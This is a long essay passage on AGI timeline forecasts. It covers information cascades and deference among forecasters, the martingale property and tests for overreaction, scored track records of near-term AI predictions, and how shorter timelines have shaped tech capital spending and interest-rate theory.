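Timelines could have shortened partly because forecasters copied one another. Many people in the AI safety community did take their dates from a few well-known forecasters. But the reversals of 2021 and 2025, and the disagreements that remain, do not look like the result of forecasters following a few leaders. There is also some evidence that before ChatGPT's release, people in this community published later dates than they privately believed.

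### How an information cascade starts

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all end up copying a mistake. In their model, people face the same choice one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

Suppose forecasters take turns announcing whether AGI will arrive before 2040. Each starts at even odds and has a private clue that points to the right answer two times out of three.

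1. The first forecaster has only one clue to go on. It points to yes, so the forecaster says yes.
2. The second forecaster can work out the first one's clue. If the second clue also points to yes, the answer is yes. If it points to no, the clues cancel out and the forecaster tosses a coin. Suppose the answer is again yes.
3. The third forecaster has heard two yeses. The first doubles the odds, but the second may have come from a coin toss, so it multiplies them by only 1.25. The odds are now 5:2 in favour. A clue pointing to no would halve them to 5:4, which still favours yes, so the third forecaster says yes whatever the clue.
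4. The fourth forecaster knows this, learns nothing from the third answer, and also says yes. So does everyone afterwards.

Everyone has behaved rationally, but answers after the second added no new evidence, so a hundred yeses justify odds of only 5:2, or 71%. In this example the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer two times in seven, however large it is. If a hundred people had pooled their clues, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

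A cascade rests on so little evidence that modest public news can end it. A test result four times as likely if the answer is no as if it is yes would change the odds of yes from 5:2 to 5:8, and the next forecaster would go back to following their own clue.

Most timeline forecasts are years or probabilities, which reveal more than a yes or no. If the third forecaster announced 56% instead of 83%, listeners could tell that their clue had pointed to no. A strict cascade is therefore less likely with numerical forecasts, but only if people can tell how much of a number comes from the forecaster's own evidence, which they usually can't.

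### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4. Three forecasters then publish early dates based on independent research, and each report should double the odds. Together they raise the odds eightfold, to 2:1, or 67%. If all three had only repeated one report, the odds should just double, to 1:2, or 33%. A reader who mistakes repetition for independent research ends up with twice the probability that the evidence supports.

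In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) wrote that few people in the AI safety community who discussed their timelines seemed to have worked them out for themselves. Clarke suspected that people throughout the community might be treating each other's views as independent when all of those views came from the same ten or so people. That would make the community too confident in its dates, whether they were early or late.

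People who do their own calculations can still share a mistake. Clarke illustrated being open about deference with a hypothetical person who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and gets a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether to accept all its assumptions. People who did this could get different dates, but those who kept the 2020 report's rate of algorithmic progress would repeat its largest error.

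### When deference makes sense

Deferring to somebody who knows more is often reasonable. Cotra once said she deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they understood the main arguments about as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the latest models. Deference becomes herding when people follow others without good reason to think those others know more, or when they count one person's evidence several times.

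A forecaster's own impression is based only on the evidence they have examined, while their all-things-considered view also reflects what other people think. The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide to action, but publishing it can mislead others. Suppose one forecaster's own impression is 2030 and another's is 2050. They compare notes and both move to 2040. A newcomer now sees two experts agreeing on 2040, although their evidence pointed to dates 20 years apart.

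One commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, tried to limit deference by stating probabilities close to their own impression. They gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. Deferring to others would make their median somewhat later, but would also raise the chance of a very early date. The commenter admitted that their impression wasn't fully independent, because it had also come from talking to many people.

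*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* expresses reluctance to give probabilities at all, partly because they contribute to information cascades. Keeping a forecast private prevents people from copying it, but also from learning from it or checking it later.

### Who defers to whom

The best evidence about deference is an October 2022 survey in which Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to name up to three people they deferred to most on timelines. The 91 respondents most often named Cotra or themselves, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Paul Christiano came next.

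The survey probably understates deference, because people like to say that they think for themselves. One reader of the results said that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly influenced even a view that felt independent. The respondents were also volunteers, and the survey did not measure how much weight they gave to each person. Still, Cotra had shortened her timeline only two months earlier, largely because she had reconsidered her own assumptions. Anyone who deferred to her had a reason to shorten their timeline too, even if they had seen no new evidence about AI.

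Metaculus makes copying easy because its users can usually see the community's forecast. Each person who copies it adds to the number of forecasters without adding any evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how common copying is, but some users clearly resist it. David Johnston, for example, moved even further from the community forecast in reaction to Gato.

The AI Futures Project is unusually open about whose opinions it uses. In August 2026, Kokotajlo assumed that coding uplift was growing more slowly than Anthropic's surveys suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. This deference made his forecast later. Had he used the surveys' rate and kept his other estimates unchanged, he would have put the Automated Coder (AC) 15 months away instead of 21. He also drew on a private estimate by Greenblatt when choosing his starting value. Cotra has deferred to Greenblatt too,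 so anyone who treats Kokotajlo, Cotra and Greenblatt as independent counts some of Greenblatt's judgement more than once.

AI Futures Project has also defended giving some weight to company researchers who expect automated research soon. It argues that if nobody at the companies thought they could build an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. The logic is sound, but the evidence may be very weak. Suppose there is a 95% chance of finding such researchers if an AC will arrive by 2029, and an 80% chance if it won't. Finding them multiplies the odds of an AC by 2029 by only about 1.2. The 80% is plausible because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join these companies, which also have reasons to encourage early predictions.

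### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

One fierce argument about deference concerns Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that its grants had depended on badly reasoned beliefs, including the 2050 median in Cotra's report. He recalled staff telling him that the report represented the organisation's outlook and that applicants should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly that view. He thought the staff were sincere but had drifted towards beliefs that their funders and friends found acceptable. He asked for evidence that anyone with a much shorter timeline had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT, and said that tolerating dissent did not count.

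Some of the replies supported part of his account. One researcher agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's view in 2020. But the researcher, who had once worked at a centre it funded, recalled an Open Philanthropy employee declining to share an opinion for fear that grantees would adopt it. The researcher thought people deferred to Open Philanthropy mainly because they respected its thinking, much as others deferred to Yudkowsky.

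Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had seemed reason enough to act urgently. He had also spent much time working out what to fund if it were only ten, five or three years away. He had not simply adopted Cotra's date. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* gives his median as about 2060, ten years later than Cotra's, and bases it on several reports. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, those reports differed greatly, with Cotra's giving about an 80% chance by 2100 and Davidson's less than 20%. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful.

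His later median does not refute Yudkowsky, who had said that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI even later. Cotra's remarks in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, support both sides. She said a date of 2032 instead of 2050 would change Open Philanthropy's priorities, so the forecast did matter for funding. She also said staff were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines, which is the opposite of what happens in a cascade.

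Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. A reply on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* tested this against the superforecasters' 2022 predictions. Cotra's report had projected that somebody would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. The superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, they should have given much higher numbers.

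Yudkowsky answered that the organisation might have preferred critics who were more conservative than it was. He said its contest for essays challenging its views had given all the prize money to entries arguing for later AI or lower risk. But he conceded that the superforecasters might have been bad at forecasting AI.

On this evidence, Open Philanthropy gave Cotra's report a lot of weight without just copying it. It is harder to tell whether applicants adjusted their views to win grants, because almost all the evidence is people's memories.

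### Pressure toward long timelines

Yudkowsky says that before ChatGPT, people lost status for expecting AGI soon, and that afterwards they could lose it for putting AGI more than 30 years away. If he is right, some published forecasts became shorter because people felt free to say what they already believed.

A 2017 exercise gives this idea some support. Ord asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, is 16 years earlier than the median in Cotra's 2020 report. The staff couldn't copy each other during the exercise, but they may have influenced each other beforehand. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines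 in 2017.

Another person recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. The speakers kept their views private because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to work on, but not that it was dangerous. A reader wished that people in this position would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their beliefs so they could later prove what they had thought.

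Kokotajlo has argued that information cascades made timelines longer on average. He asked readers of one of his posts for their own impressions and their all-things-considered views, and their own impressions put AGI notably earlier. He called this weak evidence, and the respondents had chosen to read an argument about timelines.

In summer 2022, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) among AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was still 2060. Most of them probably believed the dates they gave. AI Impacts did not publish answers under respondents' names, so they had little reason to hide an early forecast for fear of embarrassment.

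In some places the pressure now favors short timelines. A supporter of research on enhancing human intelligence complained of having approached more than five funders in the AI safety community, all of whom dismissed the idea because they expected AGI to arrive first.

### Does a cascade fit the record?

In a pure cascade, everyone gives the same answer until public news breaks the pattern. Metaculus users saw a forecast of 2032 in 2020 and, rather than keep following it, moved it to a date 15 years later over the next year. Slight news, such as the absence of GPT-4, can end a cascade, but the forecast for the site's harder AGI question also drifted later throughout 2021, which looks more like gradual reconsideration than a sudden collapse.

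The forecasters who lengthened their timelines in 2025 gave specific reasons, including METR's measurements and mistakes in their own model. Some respected company researchers were still predicting early dates at the time. Conversation probably helped spread the change, since Kokotajlo moved his median after talking to Greenblatt. But Benjamin Todd shortened his timeline that year, against the trend.

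The remaining disagreements are even harder to reconcile with a single cascade. Kokotajlo and Erdil know each other's arguments well and have debated them in public, yet their median forecasts are still more than a decade apart.

Herding within smaller groups is more plausible, because people tend to defer to colleagues they trust. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecasters' medians for the AC were up to two years apart, but by November all six contributors to the next update expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. They had all read METR's report on Anthropic in the meantime, and strong evidence can make forecasts converge without any copying. Each contributor could help separate deference from the effect of shared evidence by writing down a forecast before discussing the evidence, as Ord's colleagues did in 2017. Without that step, six matching forecasts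 from one team are much weaker evidence than six from people who have never worked together.

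## Rational updating or a hype cycle

Forecasters who never copy one another can still make the same mistake, such as overreacting to each impressive new model. Nobody can check an AGI date before AGI arrives, but researchers can examine how forecasts have changed and check shorter-range predictions that have come due. The changes alone prove little, but the shorter-range predictions show that most forecasters since 2021 underestimated AI's test scores, while company leaders and others who made bold public predictions were often too early.

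### What rational updating requires

A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event equals the average of the probabilities they expect to give later. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If someone gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance today but expects to give it 30% next year, they should give it 30% now.

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and a forecaster sees a 20% chance that it will be impressive enough to raise their probability of AGI by 2040 from 10% to 40%. In the other 80% of cases the probability must fall to 2.5%:

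0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%

If an impressive model would raise a forecaster's probability of AGI by a given date from 10% to 40%, a dull one should lower it below 10%. Forecasters who would instead stay at 10% after a dull model are updating inconsistently. Hype could shorten timelines in this way, among others, even if no one misjudges a particular model.

Yudkowsky called the Metaculus updates of 2022 "excruciatingly predictable", in effect accusing the forecasters of breaking the martingale rule. But the rule does not apply to median dates, which are what Metaculus users were publishing.

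### Why a median can keep getting earlier

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in 2035, 2050 or 2090, and expects some news that will probably be mildly encouraging.

| | Chance of this news | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 | AGI in 2090 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2050 |
| After mildly good news | 80% | 51% | 10% | 39% | 2035 |
| After very bad news | 20% | 21% | 10% | 69% | 2090 |

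The probabilities satisfy the rule. For 2035, for example, 0.8 × 51% + 0.2 × 21% = 45%. Yet the forecaster knows in advance that there is an 80% chance of moving the median 15 years earlier.

A mean date does obey the rule, but it can still move earlier many times in a row. Suppose a forecaster's mean is 2060, and each year there is a 90% chance that it moves five years earlier and a 10% chance that it moves 45 years later. The expected change is zero, but there is a 59% chance that the mean moves earlier in each of the next five years. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves more generally that, for any sequence of expected values, there is some situation in which a perfectly rational person would very probably report that sequence.

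Many timeline forecasts give AGI a real chance of taking until the next century, so they could still shift much later. A series of forecasts whose medians keep moving earlier is therefore not irrational by itself. Repeated estimates of the probability of AGI by one fixed year would be better evidence of whether forecasters are updating rationally, but few have published them.

### Measuring how much a forecast moves

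Augenblick and Rabin also devised a test for probabilities. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a Bayesian, who updates by the laws of probability, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

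The proof is short. Let *p* be today's probability and *q* tomorrow's. The martingale rule makes the average of *q* equal to *p*, so:

average of (*q* − *p*)² = average of *q*² − *p*²

*p*(1 − *p*) − average of *q*(1 − *q*) = average of *q*² − *p*²

The right-hand sides are the same. Once the event has happened or become impossible, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement from the first forecast to the end equals the initial value of *p*(1 − *p*).

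Consider an invented forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2040 goes from 10% to 40%, then to 25%, then to 60%. The movement is:

0.30² + 0.15² + 0.35² = 0.235

A Bayesian who starts at 10% would move by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average before the question resolves. This forecaster has already moved more than two and a half times as much and is still unsure. At 60% the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so a Bayesian would on average move by another 0.24 before resolution.

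One series of forecasts can't prove that the forecaster is overreacting to headlines, even though this one looks that way, because the 0.09 is an average over everything that might have happened. Most events with a 10% chance don't happen, and their forecasts may move very little on the way to zero, while forecasts for the few that do happen have to move a lot to reach 100%.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a politician who will win only by avoiding gaffes for three weeks. If the chance of a gaffe is one half each week, the probability of winning starts at 12.5% and rises to 25%, 50% and then 100% as each week passes without one. The movement along that path is 0.33, three times the expected 0.11, but a flawless forecaster will see it one time in eight. Under their test, rejecting rationality at the usual 95% level from a single path starting at 10% would require movement above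 1.64. The invented AGI forecaster's movement is a seventh of that.

The test becomes useful when applied to many series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than a Bayesian's would on average. Prices for sporting events on a large betting exchange moved about as much as expected. Some overreaction therefore seems normal even among serious forecasters, and people forecasting AI probably overreact too.

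A similar test would be hard to run on AI timelines because most records give median dates, often for changing milestones, and none of the questions has resolved. The forecasts also concern nearly the same event and respond to the same news, so a hundred forecasters may provide little more evidence than one. The reversals of 2021 and 2025 are consistent with either honest reconsideration or overreaction, and only outcomes can help show which it was.

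### Steinhardt's contest

Before 2021, forecasts showed no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 researcher survey and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, which found that users had underestimated benchmark scores. They had overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

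The first well-known miss came from Steinhardt's forecasting contest, which began in August 2021. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave full probability distributions, so he could measure how surprising each result was. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the June 2022 results on MATH and MMLU were both higher than expected, in the far tails of those distributions. Progress in recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than predicted, and only resistance to tampered images improved more slowly.

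Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which made some forecasters in the contest look more confident than they were. But Lifland, who took part, thought the MATH score would very probably have surprised him even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, using software without that limit. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50.3% by then, and AI reached that score in 2022.

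Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the prediction of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters still misjudged how suddenly scores could rise, but the grade on a single forecast can depend heavily on an arbitrary deadline.

That July, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following year. The new MATH record, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record fell at the 66th (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Metaculus users did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. Two results are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they suggest that people who took the first miss seriously could correct for it.

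### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a broader record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, who forecast 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

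| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results largely reflect the same development, so they should not count as four independent forecasting failures. If language models improved faster than expected for any reason, all four scores would tend to rise together. Both groups still clearly underestimated progress, superforecasters by more than the experts.

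The superforecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the result. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The domain experts were even more optimistic about both. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI.

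Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended each existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the formula. This is some evidence for the trend-based methods that became popular for AGI timelines, although the questions covered only a few years and many concerned things that change slowly.

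### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, who expected much faster AI progress than the superforecasters did. Most had joined through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. If enthusiasm had distorted their judgement, their near-term forecasts should have been too high.

The forecasters overestimated some results and underestimated others. They expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but it scored 80.9%. The best scores were higher than they expected on a set of cybersecurity tasks (82% rather than 62%) and on a test of simple computer use (72.6% rather than 60%). They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

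Their largest miss was on revenue, which ended the year at almost twice their median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, which is still well below the actual $30.4 billion.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's predictions with events:

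| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, for competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
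| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most about FrontierMath, but his forecast was still years too late. He gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected gains of equal size, with a rise from 2% to 4% followed by one from 10% to 12%, although steady progress at that stage is closer to doubling each time.

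Misreading the curve was an error of method, but hedging between two trends was not obviously irrational. A forecaster who gives two trends equal weight will predict something in between, and the forecast will look biased afterwards whichever trend holds. Because everyone who hedged in early 2025 would be wrong in the same direction, eighteen months of one-sided errors are weaker evidence of irrational caution than their number suggests.

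Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and several of the tests measure related skills. His own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Even so, his list includes predictions from superforecasters, researchers and an unusually aggressive scenario, and most of them were too low.

The Millennium problem is the biggest miss, but a median alone is hard to grade because it does not show how much chance the researchers gave to earlier dates. Someone with a median of 2054 who assumed the same chance every year would have given about 4% to a solution by September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040 at 60%. Adamczewski had recommended publishing at least two points on a survey's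 distribution instead of only the median, which would also make surveys easier to grade.

### The argument that it is hype

The simplest reason to distrust shorter timelines is that AI companies need investors to believe their products will soon be worth enormous sums, and an early AGI date helps. Their leaders know they can look self-interested. Amodei (2024) wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that companies praising AI's benefits can seem like propagandists, and that spending too much time "talking your book" is bad for the soul.

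These incentives are a good reason to discount what company leaders say, but they do not explain why academics and forecasters with no stake in the companies also shortened their timelines, or why superforecasters, who had prizes for accuracy, predicted too little progress. Todd also found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months he examined, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

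Jessica Taylor's harsher review, *2025 in AI predictions*, graded public predictions about that year and found that most had overestimated AI. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Early in 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor judged false in any sense that mattered. An AI commentator expected a new agent to replace half of white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. But the sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year.

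Taylor's and Todd's findings conflict less than they seem. As Taylor pointed out, the people who make striking predictions about the next year or two are mostly those who expect a lot from AI. Todd drew largely on panels where everyone had to give a number, including people who expected very little. The two lists also cover different subjects, since several of the failed predictions on Taylor's list are about AI replacing workers or surpassing people in general, while most of the underestimates on Todd's are about tests and revenue.

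A bold prediction can also succeed by luck, because if enough people guess different years, somebody will be right. Todd notes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the advance in mathematics, and that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". But Taylor's list includes somebody who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

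The strongest argument that shorter timelines reflect hype is that AI systems do better on tests than at real work. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of a set of predictions, gives a recent example. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet none could turn a one-paragraph request into an original text adventure offering ten hours of first-rate play.

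AI revenue is the best evidence against a hype cycle, because in both 2025 and 2026 it grew faster than even bullish forecasters expected. This growth shows that the models are useful, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is near, since customers also pay for tools they still have to direct.

AI has so far shown little effect on the wider economy. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

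Most forecasters had expected only small effects by this point. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and *AI 2027* places its upheavals after AI has taken over AI research. Yotzov and colleagues also published their results in February 2026, before many of that year's advances. The small effects are therefore weak evidence against short timelines, but they don't support short timelines either, because people who expect a slow transition also predicted them. They would be much stronger evidence against short timelines if AI matched people on most individual tasks for several years and employers still saw little benefit.

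Another argument for a hype cycle is that well-informed people have twice before mistaken success on narrow problems for the beginning of general intelligence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Governments cut funding in the 1970s after results fell short of such promises. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and the market collapsed by the end of the decade.

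These episodes justify some caution about any forecast that AGI is near, especially since expert systems also had paying customers. But two failures are a small sample, and the methods differ. Engineers had to extend expert systems rule by rule, which became harder as the systems grew, whereas the same training methods have improved language models across many subjects at once. A financial collapse could also slow AI by cutting budgets, but that alone would not show that anyone had misjudged the technology.

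### What accurate test forecasts show about AGI

People who forecast late dates for AGI because they expected slow progress on tests should shorten their timelines when that progress is fast. Suppose a sceptic sees a 30% chance that AI will master the hardest existing exams by 2030, and a 20% chance that this mastery would then carry over to ordinary jobs. If they think AGI by 2040 requires both, their probability of it is 30% × 20%, or 6%. If AI masters the exams in 2026, that probability should rise to 20%. More exam results should not raise it further unless they are also evidence about ordinary jobs.

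Much of the remaining disagreement about AGI concerns that second step, and predicting test scores well doesn't qualify a forecaster to judge it. In Epoch AI's review, people with early and late timelines were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including those from AI.

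Forecasters would also be wrong to move every AGI date earlier just because past forecasts of test scores were too low. Steinhardt adjusted after the first miss, and Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his errors at the end of 2025. A forecaster who has already learned from such misses has no reason to expect the next one to be in the same direction. If they still expect to be surprised by fast progress, the martingale rule implies that they should raise their probabilities now.

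The tournament will offer a more direct test in 2030, when one of its questions resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he has not, it will hardly favour either group, because superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and experts 91%.

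## What the shorter forecasts changed in investment, policy and AI safety

Shorter AGI forecasts have changed what some people in AI safety work on, and members of the US Congress now mention superintelligence when they propose laws. The effect on investment is harder to measure, because technology companies would be building many of their data centres for paying customers anyway. Meta has said its building plans take into account that superintelligence could arrive early, while Amazon and Microsoft mostly cite orders they cannot yet fill.

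### Capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lasting assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026 they plan to spend more than $720 billion, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, describes as nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, recorded how the plans grew during the year:

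| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has linked this spending to timelines most directly. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic cases. A month earlier, he had said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be less harmful than planning for superintelligence in five years when it was possible in three (Lazarus, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an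 AI bubble*, 2025).

This argument can work even if Zuckerberg thinks early superintelligence is unlikely. Suppose that building too early would waste $200 billion and building too late would cost Meta $2 trillion. Building early is then the better bet if the chance of early superintelligence is above about 9%. A forecast that raised his estimate from 2% to 15% would change the decision, but a rise from 30% to 50% would not.

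Zuckerberg also said that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power for its existing business, which could profitably use much more than it had. Ordinary demand might therefore justify much of the same spending.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited only ordinary customer demand to justify the company's spending. In a 2026 letter to shareholders, summarised by Amazon, he denied that it was spending about $200 billion "on a hunch". Customers had already committed to pay for a substantial part of the new capacity, and OpenAI alone had committed more than $100 billion. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, likewise said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

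AGI forecasts could still affect Amazon through customers such as OpenAI, which depends on investors to help pay its bills. Some of those investors may be paying for a chance to own part of the first AGI. But the spending could pay off even without AGI. Wiblin estimated in July that the industry's AI investment in 2026 would need to bring in about $600 billion a year, because chips wear out or become outdated. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of more than $200 billion a year by December, and thought a couple more years of similar growth might make the industry profitable.

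### What interest rates should show

Company leaders have reasons to sound confident, so some economists have looked for AGI expectations in the bond market instead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

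A standard formula in economics shows the size of the effect:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of death, and *g* is the growth of consumption. The number *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the interest rate by eight percentage points. An extra 1% yearly risk of extinction raises it by one point.

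Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and found that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. They considered share prices a worse guide because faster growth could raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

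A third possibility is that the formula leaves out something important. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new products as well as more of the old ones, people may want to save for the new ones. For example, someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing has a good reason to save for it.

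### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how the bond market reacts to AI news. The 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. It measures how US government bond yields changed from six weeks before each release to six weeks after, and repeats the analysis using three weeks on each side. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying the bond at today's price and holding it until it matures.

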